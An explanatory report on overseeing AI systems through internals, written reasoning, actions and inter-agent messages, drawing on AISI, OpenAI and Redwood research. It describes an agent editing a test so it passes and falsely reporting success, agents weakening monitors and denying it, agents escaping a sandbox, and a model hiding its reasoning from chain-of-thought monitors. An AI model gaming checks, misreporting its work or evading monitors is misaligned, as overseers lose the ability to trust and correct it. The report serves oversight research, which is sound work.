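# Diversifying oversight of AI systems across internals, reasoning traces, actions and communication between agents

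## What can the overseers of an AI system observe?

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it does and whether that is what its developers and users intended. Most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time, or agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can work through a long task with little supervision. Overseers may be people, ordinary programs or other models, and any of these that reviews evidence and flags suspected misbehaviour is called a monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government's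 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

AI agents leave more evidence of their work than human employees do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists logs, written reasoning and internal activations among the by-products that make an AI system's work easier to audit than the same work done by a person. It adds that agents can be monitored continuously, which human employees would not accept. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) sorts the evidence into four "oversight surfaces": internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. An oversight surface, or oversight channel, is a source of evidence about what an AI system is doing.

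### What each channel consists of

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers that the layers produce along the way are the model's activations. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, a single token produces 640,000 activations, even counting only one vector per layer, and none is labelled. Overseers therefore need a white-box method, one that examines a model's activations or weights (the numbers fixed by training) as well as its outputs. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier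 that in its basic form multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and raises a flag when the total passes a threshold.

The chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. It consists of ordinary tokens, which the software feeds back into the network, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning in human language gives overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave, but they acknowledge that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. The CoT may not be a full account of the computation that produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from internal computation to reasoning text to monitor, with further links from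 reasoning to action when the system is an agent, and information can be lost at any link.

Actions begin as text too. To run a program, an agent writes a tool call, a short structured string that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The software around the model, usually called the harness, executes the call and returns the tool's output to the model. The call and the output are recorded in a transcript, but the call also leaves traces elsewhere, such as a changed file on the host machine or a connection in the network log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST and two American security agencies published guidance in October 2026 that names four layers to monitor: model, harness, host and network.

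Communication between agents covers the messages agents send each other and the files, notes or memory entries that several agents read and write. Nearly all of this is currently text, which people and monitors can read directly. It overlaps with the record of actions, since writing to a shared folder is also a tool call. It differs from the other evidence because it shows how two systems interact, and an overseer who reads one agent's transcript at a time sees only one side of that interaction.

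### Auditing, monitoring and investigating

Overseers put these channels to three uses, which differ in how much time they allow and in who chooses the situation.

Auditing comes before deployment. The auditor designs the scenario, can repeat it hundreds of times and can devote substantial resources to each attempt. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments, observe how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. Because the scenario is artificial, a model may recognise it as a test and behave differently.

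Monitoring happens while the system is doing real work, so the overseer no longer picks the situation, and the system produces far more than people can read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one frontier model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text, alongside conventional security and network monitoring. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors of this kind are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use inside their own companies.

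What such a monitor can be used for depends on how quickly it works. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, but reviews arrived about 30 minutes later, by which time a colleague may already have merged the agent's code into the main codebase. Monitoring was faster in September 2026, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

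Investigators start work after something has gone wrong. They have time to follow one thread through months of logs, but they can use only the records that somebody kept. Activations are lost when the computation ends unless the developer saves them, but a developer who has kept the exact text and the exact version of the model can closely reproduce them by running the text through the model again. Developers can also rerun oversight on stored records. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew how this incident had unfolded,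 and the next one may look different.

### One edited test in four records

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that runs software and compares the result with the right answer. This software should add sales tax to an invoice. The test expects 107.50, but the software returns 100.00 because it leaves the tax out. The agent changes the expected figure in the test file to 100.00 and reruns the test, which now passes. It then sends a message to a release agent, which ships finished software, saying that the invoice code passes all its tests and that the release can rely on it. The edit is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task.

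The action record shows what the agent did. Anyone who compares the files before and after will find one changed number in the test and no change in the tax code. The comparison does not show why the agent made the edit, and programmers do change tests for good reasons, such as when the tax rate has changed and the old figure is out of date. To judge the edit, a reviewer has to know what the right answer was. The agent's own summary can make this harder, because the reviewer reads the explanation along with the code and tends to accept the stated intent, according to a Help Net Security report on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. The analysts did not measure reviewers at work; they applied hazard methods from aviation and nuclear power to a composite developer pieced together from public disclosures. In a real case from 6 October 2026, an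 agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later wrongly claimed that it had not, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026). A dispute like that has to be settled from the files rather than from the agent's account.

The agent's reasoning text might reveal its motive. If it wrote before the edit that the tax logic was hard to trace and that changing the expected figure would be quicker, the motive would be fairly clear to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), an OpenAI paper, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions in practical settings. But if the agent wrote that the test looked outdated, the overseer would have to work out whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse. The agent might also have written nothing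 on the subject. OpenAI reported that the agent that removed the monitor, and another that had suppressed security alerts three days earlier, had both considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company still wrote that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour".

A probe on the activations could pick up something that appears in neither the files nor the reasoning. If its designers had trained it on examples of deceptive writing, its score might rise at the words "passes all its tests", but an overseer could not tell from the score which file to open. The score might also stay low, because the sentence is literally true and the training examples may have contained only outright lies. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) groups more elaborate tools together as activation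 verbalizers, which use a separately trained model to translate activations into natural language. These could provide a description instead of a number, but the overseer would have to rely on the translation.

The message to the release agent looks unremarkable by itself, and only an overseer who compares it with the edited test can see that it is misleading. The message is useful as evidence because it shows where the false assurance went, and so which later work someone must now check. The release agent's own records would look clean on every channel, because it received a plausible report and acted on it in good faith, yet it is the agent that ships invoices without tax.

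### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss improper behavior or flag acceptable behavior. If an agent improperly edited a test in 20 of 1,000 coding sessions and the other 980 were acceptable, the monitor could miss some of the 20 or wrongly flag some of the 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper edit | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable session | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, here 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Because misbehaviour is rare, even a 5 percent false-alarm rate means that only 15 of the 64 flags reviewers receive are real. Lowering the monitor's threshold would catch more improper edits but also give reviewers more flags to check. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI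 Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to a warning from cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Overseers can get around the trade-off by letting a monitor that uses little compute over-report and having a more careful one sort the results. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes such a design. Activation probes screen first, and false alarms are acceptable at this stage. An AI reviewer then examines recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. The company's internal coding traffic and its largest training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI also forwards a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes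 let through, to find what they missed.

This kind of sampling needs many sessions. In the table, 936 sessions drew no flag, so a 5 percent sample would include about 47 of them and contain, on average, 0.25 improper edits. With 100,000 sessions at the same rates, the sample would contain about 25. Even then, it would reveal only the misses that the reviewer recognises, so a blind spot shared by the probe and the reviewer would make the measured miss rate lower than the true one. To measure a miss rate accurately, an overseer needs cases whose answer is already known, which usually means staging them in an audit.

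### What AISI concluded about the future of the channels

These error rates depend on how present models work, and could change. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge how long present conditions will last, drawing on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts at frontier AI developers, in government, in non-governmental organisations and in academia. Its abstract lists five sources of evidence: model behaviour, chain of thought, activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. Unlike the four surfaces in this report, which are all places where an overseer can look, the five sources include ways of building and training a model that affect what an overseer can see.

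The team identified the properties of each source that oversight relies on. They also found more than twenty degradation pathways, which are developments that would make a source less informative. One example is a change of architecture that would let models reason at length without writing anything down.

Taylor, the lead author, explained the ratings in a summary on the web forum LessWrong. Severity has four grades, from low to extremely high. The top grade means that a pathway would substantially compromise its channel with no clear fallback. Likelihood follows the PHIA yardstick, a scale from British intelligence assessment that assigns a range of probability to each term. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that the pathway will have the listed severity before AI research and development is fully automated.

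Because of that last condition, the ratings cover only the period before AI systems can do all the work of AI research. They do not extend to systems far beyond human ability, so a low rating does not mean that a channel will survive later. The ratings also have no calendar dates, because how soon a "likely" pathway might take effect depends partly on how fast AI research is automated. They are the AISI team's own judgements, informed by the interviews, and nobody can yet check them against events.

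The central finding is that "current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". It depends more on the pathways taken together than on any one of them. This is reasonable because if five pathways were independent and each had a 55 percent chance of materialising, the chance that none would materialise would be under 2 percent. But many of them share causes, such as more training and more capable models, which raises both the chance that none materialises and the chance that several materialise together.

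Existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems", according to UK AISI, and developers could still gain by applying them more widely. Taylor, speaking for himself, calls current oversight decent, "not great, not terrible". He writes that overseers can usually catch a model when it deliberately does something bad, though perhaps not when it merely does careless, low-quality work. Cases where the model is unaware of its own flaw, such as a hidden trigger planted during training, are usually much harder to catch.

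AISI has since begun to replace judgement with measurement. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on the properties they had tracked in tests of frontier models before release. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

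## How long will written reasoning remain a reliable sign of what a model is doing?

The coding agent that changed the expected figure in a test may or may not have written down why it did so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from AI developers, AISI and other organisations, distinguishes two reasons why models write out their reasoning. One is necessity, because a task may be too hard for the model to finish without recording intermediate results. The other is propensity, because training may have left the model with a tendency to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks. How long overseers can rely on the text depends largely on which reason applies.

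### Necessity and propensity

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models, have to write out long chains of reasoning because of how information moves between their layers. Each layer can use earlier tokens, but only the results from the layers beneath it. A result that first appears in layer 70 therefore cannot reach layer 10 of any later token unless the model writes it down, because only the written token is fed back into the first layer. This limits how many steps the model can take without writing when each step depends on the one before. For longer chains, the text serves as the model's working memory.

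Suppose an overseer knows that a certain model cannot plan a multi-stage break-in to a computer network without writing. If the overseer can read the model's reasoning and finds no trace of a plan, the model probably did not make one, even if it had every incentive to hide it. Necessity therefore gives stronger assurance than propensity. A model that usually mentions its motives may stop when its training or instructions change, and the overseer could then no longer tell honest work from unspoken misconduct by reading its reasoning. The overseer of the invoice agent has only propensity to rely on, because changing one number in a test file takes hardly any thought.

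The argument that models need to reason in text also has limits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* splits this argument, which it calls the externalized reasoning property, into two claims: transformers must use the text as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and humans can by default understand that text. The second claim depends on habits that models acquire from human writing, and training could change those habits. Even readable text may show only the long, harmless part of the work, while a short incriminating step happens in the activations. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning. For example, an agent that already has the right permissions could delete a company's records with one command.

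Experiments give the necessity argument some support. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026), cites two 2025 studies that used tasks on which models did well only if they reasoned in writing. The experimenters searched for prompts that would let a model complete the task without alerting a monitor, and the models struggled to do both. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors still expect that a developer could eventually train a model to do both by hiding information in ordinary-looking text.

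Models' propensity to write down thoughts that a task doesn't require them to record can be informative while it lasts. One such thought is the suspicion that they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI checked whether six models wrote that they suspected this. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures don't measure how often a model had worked out that it was in a test but didn't write it down.

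*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study that found an advantage for monitors with access to the chain of thought, measures how much a reader can learn from the text, whichever reason put it there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its three designs:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change the prompt in some runs, and a classifier has to tell from the reasoning whether they did.
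- A process test starts from a correct answer to a difficult question, and the classifier has to identify the steps that the model used to reach it.
- An outcome-property test asks the classifier to predict some property of the response, such as whether it contains a particular kind of error.

A high score means that the written reasoning is useful now, but it doesn't show whether the model had to write it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning.

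### Influences that the text leaves out

A model's written reasoning can omit what decided its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic tested faithfulness by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers, but they often wrote false justifications for them instead of mentioning the hints.

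These results became standard evidence against trusting written reasoning, but later work has qualified them. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can affect the written steps even if the model never mentions it. The model might examine the suggested option first and look harder for arguments in its favour. They also applied other measures of faithfulness and found that, for at least some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under these measures. The 25 percent figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used, but it probably understates how often the hint left some trace in the written reasoning.

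The hint experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, because following a hint is easy enough to do without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises this objection to faithfulness tests in general, since most of them use simple questions and do not separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. When a model omits a hint, this shows that overseers should not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that the model did nothing wrong. It does not settle whether a model could omit an entire plan for a difficult attack.

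False justifications may be a bigger practical problem than omissions, because they may mislead a monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. In one AISI test, a monitor missed more violations after it received the full reasoning.

### Training pressure on the text

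Developers make models better at reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the patterns that led to a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so the reasoning can contain things that training would punish in an answer, including an intention to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), among other studies, for the observation that misbehaving models often state in their reasoning what they are doing, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that monitors reading the reasoning can catch more misbehavior than monitors reading only actions.

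The same research is also the basis for a warning against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who sees "Let's hack" may want to penalise it, but because the penalty applies to the words, the model can avoid it either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning the cheating, and the reward is the same in both cases. Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. Training a model to give agreeable answers may affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers who use a CoT monitor to find and fix opportunities to cheat may, over several training runs, be left with the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

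Another problem is that rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning in readable English. A long training run could therefore push the text towards a shorthand that helps the model solve problems but means little to a reader.

OpenAI accidentally tested the effect of direct pressure on the chain of thought when the grading process in some of its RL runs took it into account, contrary to company policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would cause a loss. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion, estimating that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that the incident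 would otherwise have caused. Monitorability thus seems to survive a small amount of pressure, but the incident cannot show how much pressure would damage it.

Some developers deliberately put far more pressure on the chain of thought. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a survey of published training methods on LessWrong, describes one developer that optimised the chain of thought heavily against a reward model, a separate network that scores text. The reward model gave longer reasoning higher scores, the trained model exploited this, and the developer had to recalibrate the scoring repeatedly. Any effects of this training on the model's reasoning carry over to systems built on it.

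Training might also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the answer, meaning how much a reader who knows the reasoning can infer about the answer. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression of the text, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. This is promising for models with a known and deliberate fault. But if a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, such training can restore only its tendency to do so, and later training could remove that tendency again.

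### Harder problems without written steps

A model's need to write out its reasoning protects oversight only on tasks above a certain level of difficulty, and that level is rising. In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor and colleagues tried to measure it by testing how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written working. They expressed difficulty as the time the problem would take a student who competes at a high level in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

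Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took. Competition problems are also unusual in being compact and self-contained, and a model that can solve one silently might still need to write in order to plan an intrusion into an unfamiliar network. Still, a nearly sevenfold rise is large. An overseer could defensibly assume that earlier models would leave written traces of any plan as demanding as a ten-minute problem, but has much less reason to assume this of Astra.

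OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, compares the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It uses two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the text of its reasoning. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and produces the base model. Lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better prediction of the next token, improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some changes of architecture.

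The finding on perplexity is troubling because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. Written reasoning can become less necessary as a side effect of making a better model, even if the developer avoids risky designs and never grades the reasoning. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

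Cost adds to this pressure. The Russian business outlet Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful one that wrote less. The small model is easier to monitor, but the longer text takes more computation and time. For a company that answers millions of requests, this is a recurring expense, and the benefit is hard to see when nothing goes wrong.

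Models still need written reasoning for long, difficult tasks. None of these results show a model doing anything close to a project that would take a skilled person several days without writing out its reasoning. But such a project consists of many small decisions, and the one an overseer cares about may be among the easiest. For example, an agent may need to write thousands of words to trace a fault through a large program, but may be able to decide to edit the test instead without writing anything.

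### Control over the wording

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still be able to choose what the text reveals. CoT controllability is a model's ability to change its written reasoning when instructed to, and overseers want it to be low. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published a test of it called CoT-Control. They added instructions about the reasoning to questions from existing benchmarks. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score is the share of reasoning texts in which the model follows the instruction.

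The 13 models in the study did badly at following instructions about their reasoning. Press accounts give the same lowest score, 0.1 percent, but different highest scores. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10 percent. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4 percent. The models did better when the instruction applied to their final answers, complying in 37.8 to 69.3 percent of cases. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote that it had slipped, and then used it four more times.

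The Decoder also reports that, among models with published weights, larger ones had more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and harder tasks reduced this control. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by up to four percentage points. Reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI considered these results encouraging, since a model that cannot avoid using a particular word in its reasoning seems unlikely to be able to hide its motives there.

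Later results were less encouraging. OpenAI tested controllability in its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 13,000 tasks. On reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In March, OpenAI had reported only 0.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at a length of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Control gets harder as texts grow, so the fair comparison is with Sol and GPT-5.5.

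AISI found a similar trend and a similar limit when it told models to omit specified content from their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave out content this way in ordinary use.

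The March study found that reinforcement learning lowers controllability, while OpenAI's November study found that it can raise it. The results may differ because reinforcement learning can reward different things. The March result concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem. That reward does not depend on whether the reasoning follows instructions, so the model can become worse at following them in its reasoning while its answers improve. A different training programme might reward a model for following detailed instructions over a long task, and that habit could carry over into its reasoning. It might also include text written by other models, and OpenAI found that model-generated data can raise controllability. This explanation is an inference from what the two studies measured. If it is right, developers have to measure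 the effect of reinforcement learning on controllability again each time they change the training recipe.

Controllability is also different from concealment. These tests tell the model exactly what to leave out of its reasoning. To hide misconduct on its own, a model would have to work out what a monitor would find suspicious and keep that out of the text without doing its task worse. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. High controllability therefore does not show that a model deceives anyone, though it does remove one reason for thinking that it could not.

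### How a network can reason without writing

The discussion so far applies to models whose results return to the bottom layer only through text, but engineers can build other routes. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. The vector that leaves the top layer goes back in at the bottom, so the layers can work on their own earlier results. Each pass adds a round of dependent steps that don't appear in the transcript.

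Latent reasoning lets a model take many reasoning steps before it writes a word. COCONUT, a design that researchers at Meta published in 2024, does this by feeding the model's final vector directly into the next step instead of a token. The vector also has room for far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each has space for 128,000 bits. Nobody knows how much of that space a model would use, but a monitor that can read tokens directly would need a white-box method to learn anything from the vector.

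Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model's design permits without a person being able to read it. They treat the model's whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers, and mark the points where a person could read the content. In an ordinary model, these points are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of manageable size that does the same computation.

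Depth counts only the steps that have to wait for one another. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. It performs seven additions, but its depth is three. Adding 8,000 numbers takes a depth of only 13. Making a network wider therefore adds little depth, while adding layers or loops adds a lot. This matters for oversight because, under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, no shallow circuit of practical size can solve certain planning problems.

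For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to the upper bound for the largest version. The depth changes when information can travel by another route. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in a vector, and C the number of reasoning steps taken without text.

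| Design | What carries information forward | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Tokens that a person can read | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state that passes from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | The final vector, which replaces the token | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Stored activations that later runs read and update | No limit in terms of L, T or D |

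Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since made the measure more specific. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out rules for which points count as readable. The model must have learned from human-understandable material to produce the output at that point, nobody may have added new kinds of output such as raw vectors, and nobody may have altered the model to use its tokens as a code for some other type of data. For a standard transformer, their version of the depth is approximately

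L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A network with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, working on a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. If the software looped the whole stack four times for each token, the depth would be 27,520. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would bring it to 6.88 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and depth in such models has grown slowly for years.

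Looping alone does not make a model opaque, because a network that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one with 120 separate layers. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, departs from the standard design by drafting many tokens together and revising them over several passes, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. The paper warns that future latent reasoning models may not do so, especially after extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes.

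A developer can calculate the depth from the design before spending anything on training, but the figure therefore ignores what training does to the text. A model's depth under the Redwood rules would stay the same if reinforcement learning turned its reasoning into gibberish, or if it learned to do in one pass what used to take several written steps. Depth is an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, and better training can bring a model closer to that limit without raising it. The measure is also occasionally misleading. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of trivial operations, but they consider the high figure for Kimi-K3 a real, if moderate, concern.

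Experts disagree about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning on a large scale. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the depth of their models, which would at least let outsiders see if developers adopt it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in the system card, its safety report on the model, that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors. "We take very seriously the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability", the company wrote, as quoted in a LessWrong commentary, *astra is hard to monitor*. In the card, OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and treats the model's alignment as the main safeguard. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI understates the decrease.

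The tests behind that statement show that the model could control more than its wording. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model in some cases wrote substantially less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. Its monitorability fell further when the researchers explicitly instructed it to evade the monitor. Writing less is a failure of propensity, and it is harder for a monitor to handle than misleading text, which the monitor can at least compare with the model's actions. The attacks without reasoning text suggest that necessity also failed, at least for tasks of that difficulty.

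OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a general pattern in which models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. It is difficult to separate these trends using a monitor's flags, since a model would draw fewer flags if it behaved better or if it hid more.

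It is unclear why Astra became harder to monitor. According to some press reports, it may be a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to concerns about the design by saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That rules out latent reasoning on the scale of thousands of steps. But Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's other recent models, because those may have been no deeper than GPT-4 or even shallower. Even a doubling would equal years of the usual growth in depth. Better pretraining could also explain part of the decline in monitorability, but outsiders cannot tell how much without details that OpenAI has not published.

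The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. thezvi expects CoT monitoring at OpenAI to soon lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that for now monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions along with its reasoning.

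## What can a model's internal activations reveal, and what could make them harder to read?

When GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks without writing any reasoning, a chain-of-thought monitor had nothing to read. The model still had to compute activations for every token. White-box methods, which can examine these activations, could therefore take over some of the monitoring if written reasoning becomes less informative. The simplest such method, the probe, is already in commercial use.

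### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with breaking into computer systems. The developer first collects a few thousand prompts and labels each one 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The next step is to run every prompt through the model and record the activation vector h at one layer, often near the middle of the stack. A training program then looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a single extra number b, called the bias. It adjusts them until the score

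sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out close to 1 for most harmful prompts and close to 0 for most others. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1.

As an example with vectors of only three numbers, let h = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), w = (0.8, 1.0, 0.5) and b = −0.4. The products are 0.96, −0.5 and 1.0, their sum plus the bias is 1.06, and the score is about 0.74. Whether this score raises an alarm depends on the threshold, which the developer chooses last, using labelled examples held out from training.

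The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. This works if the network represents the concept as close to a single direction. Many concepts seem to be represented this way, but a developer can't assume that any particular one is.

A probe takes very little compute because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. For a vector of 8,000 numbers, the probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate monitor with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion. The developer also has to choose how to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict on a whole prompt, for example by taking their average or maximum, and this choice matters a great deal.

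### What a probe learns from its labels

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and records of tool use.

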